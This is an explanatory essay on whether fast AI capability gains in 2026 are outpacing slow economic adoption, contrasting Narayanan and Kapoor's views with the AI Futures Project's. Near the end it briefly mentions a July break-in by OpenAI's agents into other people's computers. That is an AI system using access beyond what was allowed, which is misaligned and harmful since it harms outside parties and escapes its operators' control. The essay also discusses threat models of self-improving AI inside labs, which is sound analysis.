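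These scores come from different setups, which makes the rise look larger than it was. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard setup, a model carries forward notes it has selected. An adapted setup preserves the model's reasoning between moves, so the model can reuse earlier work. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people, including TNW's own reporters, compared a score of 99.9 per cent from the adapted setup with an older model's 7.8 per cent from the standard one. The table separates the two setups for OpenAI's models. Its spring score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and its November scores from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

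| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Even on the standard setup, the score rose from under 1 per cent to 70.3 per cent in well under a year. The adapted score is a better guide to what customers can do with the system, because they can use whatever software makes it work best. Success at small games doesn't show that a system can do a job, but AI also improved quickly at mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that in September AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics. According to Faisal, Levent Alpöge proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, with the help of Anthropic's Claude.

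Use has grown more slowly. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December, though the share is above 60 per cent among computing and publishing firms. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53 per cent of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily. Todd estimates that people had help from AI in 5.7 per cent of work tasks at the end of 2025.

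Business results have changed least. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Profit is an imperfect measure, however. If every accounting firm uses AI to save £100 on a tax return and competition then lowers the fee by £100, clients gain but profits stay the same. The share also doesn't show whether the effect grew at companies that already had one. But Todd, who expects rapid progress in AI, doesn't see large effects on national income or employment yet either.

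### The case for gradual change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected this gap between capability and effect. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity. They think AI will transform the economy and society, but "on the timescale of decades" (quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*).

Narayanan's slides on the essay *AI as Normal Technology* divide the path from invention to social change into four stages. First, researchers develop a method, such as a language model. A company then turns it into a product, such as a coding assistant. Next, some people learn to make simple apps with it. Much later, organisations and laws adapt.

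Each stage has its own limits on speed. The game-playing system AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to expand road tests gradually to keep them safe. A hospital tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice, which gives other hospitals a good reason to adopt such tools slowly. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the problems with not modernising it are obvious.

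Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when developers create it. Society therefore has many chances to intervene, and the speed of technical progress matters less than it seems. They can accept that danger depends on how fast change comes compared with how fast society adapts, but they think people should measure that change by how quickly AI is deployed rather than how quickly it improves. Even if AI produced a century of research progress in ten years, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, the results could take several decades to reach daily life.

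The newsletter AI as Normal Technology also objects to evidence often cited to show that people are adopting AI unusually fast. ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months, but it apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users chose them on any given day. Making a tool available to millions of people is only one step towards changing how they work.

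They admit that AI feels faster than earlier technologies and no longer dismiss this as an illusion. People who bought a home computer in the 1990s had often spent years getting used to the internet at work or at a friend's house while prices fell. A new AI feature reaches everyone at once, so people have to keep deciding whether to use it, which takes time and attention even when they decide against it. A school, for example, needs a policy on AI essays as soon as a few pupils can produce them.

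### The reply that the fastest users set the pace

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply published the same year by the AI Futures Project, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may spend years choosing a sepsis tool, but a doctor can ask ChatGPT about a patient today without permission. The reply cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. The gap between these figures shows how much the wording of the question matters, and neither figure shows how often AI changed a patient's treatment.

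The AI Futures Project is most concerned with the use of AI by AI companies, governments and armed forces. It expects that within two to ten years AI companies will have systems that help build better ones, which then do the same, until AI is far more capable than people. AI companies face few of the barriers that slow down hospitals, because they understand the technology, have little regulation to satisfy and can use a new model as soon as it works. If AI does improve in this way, slow adoption by everyone else won't protect society much.

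Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI improving itself would lead to superintelligence, because many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system. Better AI wouldn't remove the need to test drugs on patients or economic policies on populations. The AI Futures Project answers that AI may learn to do more with less evidence. It argues that self-driving cars can't inherently require two decades of testing, since teenagers can learn to drive in a few months of occasional practice. A reader of the reply thought this comparison unfair, because evolution may already have given people many of the skills they use to drive. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself.

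*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field for the research organisation RAND, separates the question of how fast AI will spread from that of how soon highly capable AI will arrive. Someone can expect such systems within a few years and still think the economy will take decades to change. The survey describes the evidence as mixed. In one experiment, consultants using AI did more and better work on tasks within its abilities but considerably worse work on tasks outside them. In a 2025 trial, experienced programmers were 19 per cent slower when using AI, although they believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools in that trial are now well out of date, but the result is still a reason not to rely on people's own estimates of their productivity.

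Sarma and colleagues think the dispute over how quickly AI will spread will be harder to settle gradually than disputes about capability. Electricity took decades to raise measured productivity, partly because factories had to reorganise around it. Weak economic effects today could therefore mean that AI will always spread slowly, or that companies are still reorganising to use it. People who expect AI to spread quickly also argue that much more capable systems could remove the obstacles to their own adoption. If so, today's figures can neither refute nor support their view.

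### What each side predicted

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that 2027 would look pretty much like 2025. So far, this has held up well for most workers and the economy as a whole, but much less well for mathematicians and the people who had to fix the PHP flaws that AI helped expose.

They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, because they think skilled forecasters are already almost as accurate as chance allows. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of professional forecasters led the best AI programs by about 20 points per question in a regular contest. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the lead had shrunk to 0.26 points, far too little to distinguish from luck. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, says the Forecasting Research Institute also found in July that AI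 had probably matched skilled people. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes further, saying AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters. Alexander helped write the reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, so he has a stake in the question.

The prediction has therefore not failed yet. Narayanan and Kapoor should expect parity if skilled people are already near the limit, but we would also see parity just before AI pulled ahead. Results over the next year or two should be much more informative.

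The AI Futures Project's most important prediction, a loop of self-improvement beginning between 2027 and 2035, isn't due yet. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, includes predictions for earlier dates. Todd reports that, by the group's own assessment, events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario. If that pace continued, an event set two years after publication would happen about three to ten months late. The scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn, putting it at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

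So far the AI Futures Project has been more accurate about capability and revenue, while Narayanan and Kapoor have been more accurate about the wider economy. These results are compatible. The two sides disagree mainly about what happens if AI becomes able to do most AI research, and neither side's view on that has been tested.

### Whether progress is speeding up

AI companies already use AI for much of their own work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its progress from this use. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and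 investment.

The following month, however, the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In recursive self-improvement, AI helps to build its successors.

Both statements could be true. Suppose each year's improvements take 30 per cent more work to find than the previous year's, and AI lets researchers do 30 per cent more work. Progress would then stay steady, but it would have slowed without AI. The October finding is better evidence about acceleration because it uses a measure the company tracked over time. Still, it covers only one company, which designed the measure itself.

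Over a longer period, there are signs that AI progress is accelerating. Todd says that AI capabilities have improved faster since 2024 than before, and that he was wrong to expect progress to slow towards the older trend. Sarma and colleagues report a similar pattern in the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. This length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and later data suggest that it may now be doubling faster. More money and computing power could explain such a rise even if AI is not helping to improve itself.

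Even a steady doubling time can put increasing pressure on society. If the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every seven months, a system that can handle one-hour tasks today will handle tasks of about 3 hours in a year, 11 hours in two years and 35 hours in three. The increase in the third year is about ten times the increase in the first. If the adjustments society has to make grow in the same way, the lag in the earlier model keeps growing, because it levels off only when conditions change at a constant speed.

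### Forecasts that expected too little

Society can prepare for a change in advance only if it expects the change. Todd compared forecasts of AI with what had happened by October 2026. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public were among those who underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. The table gives some of the results, including Todd's own forecasts.

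| Subject | Who made the forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
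| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers surveyed in 2024 | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |
| Large effects on national income and jobs | Most forecasters | Not by now | None so far |

The last row shows that forecasters were wrong mainly about what AI could do and how much it could earn. Their forecasts of its effect on the economy were much better. They have sometimes overestimated capability too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes forecasts of nearly 90 per cent on a test of software repairs, but the year's best score was closer to 80.

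Todd thinks leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He says their forecasts would have worked well for anyone who assumed that what the leaders expected in six months would take six to eighteen months. But a change that takes three times as long as expected is a serious problem for a business that hired people or borrowed money because of the forecast.

Steady progress can be hard to see in test scores. Todd notes that he used to treat a rise from 2 to 4 per cent as much smaller than one from 10 to 20 per cent, although both are doublings. The rise from 0.43 to 7.8 per cent on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3 would have looked small on a chart, but it was an eighteenfold increase. Less than two months later, the next major model scored over 60 per cent.

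A government that can adapt quickly can still act too late if it underestimates how soon a danger will arrive. Suppose it can introduce compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders in two years and expects AI to make biological attacks much easier in six, so it waits four years before starting. If the danger arrives after three years, the screening comes three years late, although the government could have had it ready a year early. But preparing for a danger that never arrives wastes money, so the government should compare the cost of starting early with the harm of being late.

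### Harm before wide use

Average use of AI is a good guide to how soon it will affect most jobs, because employers have to adopt the technology before they can replace workers with it. If most companies adopt it slowly, wages may hardly change for years. Average use is a poor guide to crime, because one criminal who adopts AI early could shut down a hospital even if most others are slow to use it.

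In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. They are still confident that society can manage such attacks, but this depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers and on how much governments invest in defence. They point out that for years programs have been far better than unaided people at finding software flaws. Anyone could download many of these programs, yet they became important tools for defenders. A biological attacker needs more than knowledge, so governments can also control dangerous materials and equipment.

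But Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect this to happen by itself. They recall that early internet attacks did billions of dollars in damage before defences improved, and they expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They criticise the US government for doing too little to prepare. Slow adoption could increase that risk if attackers use the latest AI while a hospital is still deciding whether to buy it.

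Danger can also begin inside an AI company. Sarma and colleagues note that if AI takes over much of AI research, a laboratory's systems could become much more capable before the public has used them. Governments might not notice in time, even if AI were still spreading slowly through the rest of society. Amodei's proposed waiting period is partly a response to this possibility.

The July break-in by OpenAI's agents was a small example of harm that began inside a company, since no customer had adopted them for that purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably reply that giving a system enough access to reach other people's computers is already a form of deployment. In that case, deployment can be dangerous long before a technology spreads through society, and surveys of businesses and employees would not reveal the danger.

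Armed forces are another exception, because an army can use a new weapon without the rest of the economy adopting it. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because much of it is secret and it raises different problems. The AI Futures Project considers it central, and mentions $800 million in contracts that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in 2025.

The most useful figures on these dangers would come from inside the companies. Sarma and colleagues suggest measuring the share of AI research that AI systems do, and rethinking any plan that assumes slow progress if that share passes 50 per cent. The companies are best placed to measure this, but they may not want to publish a number that could help their competitors or attract regulators.
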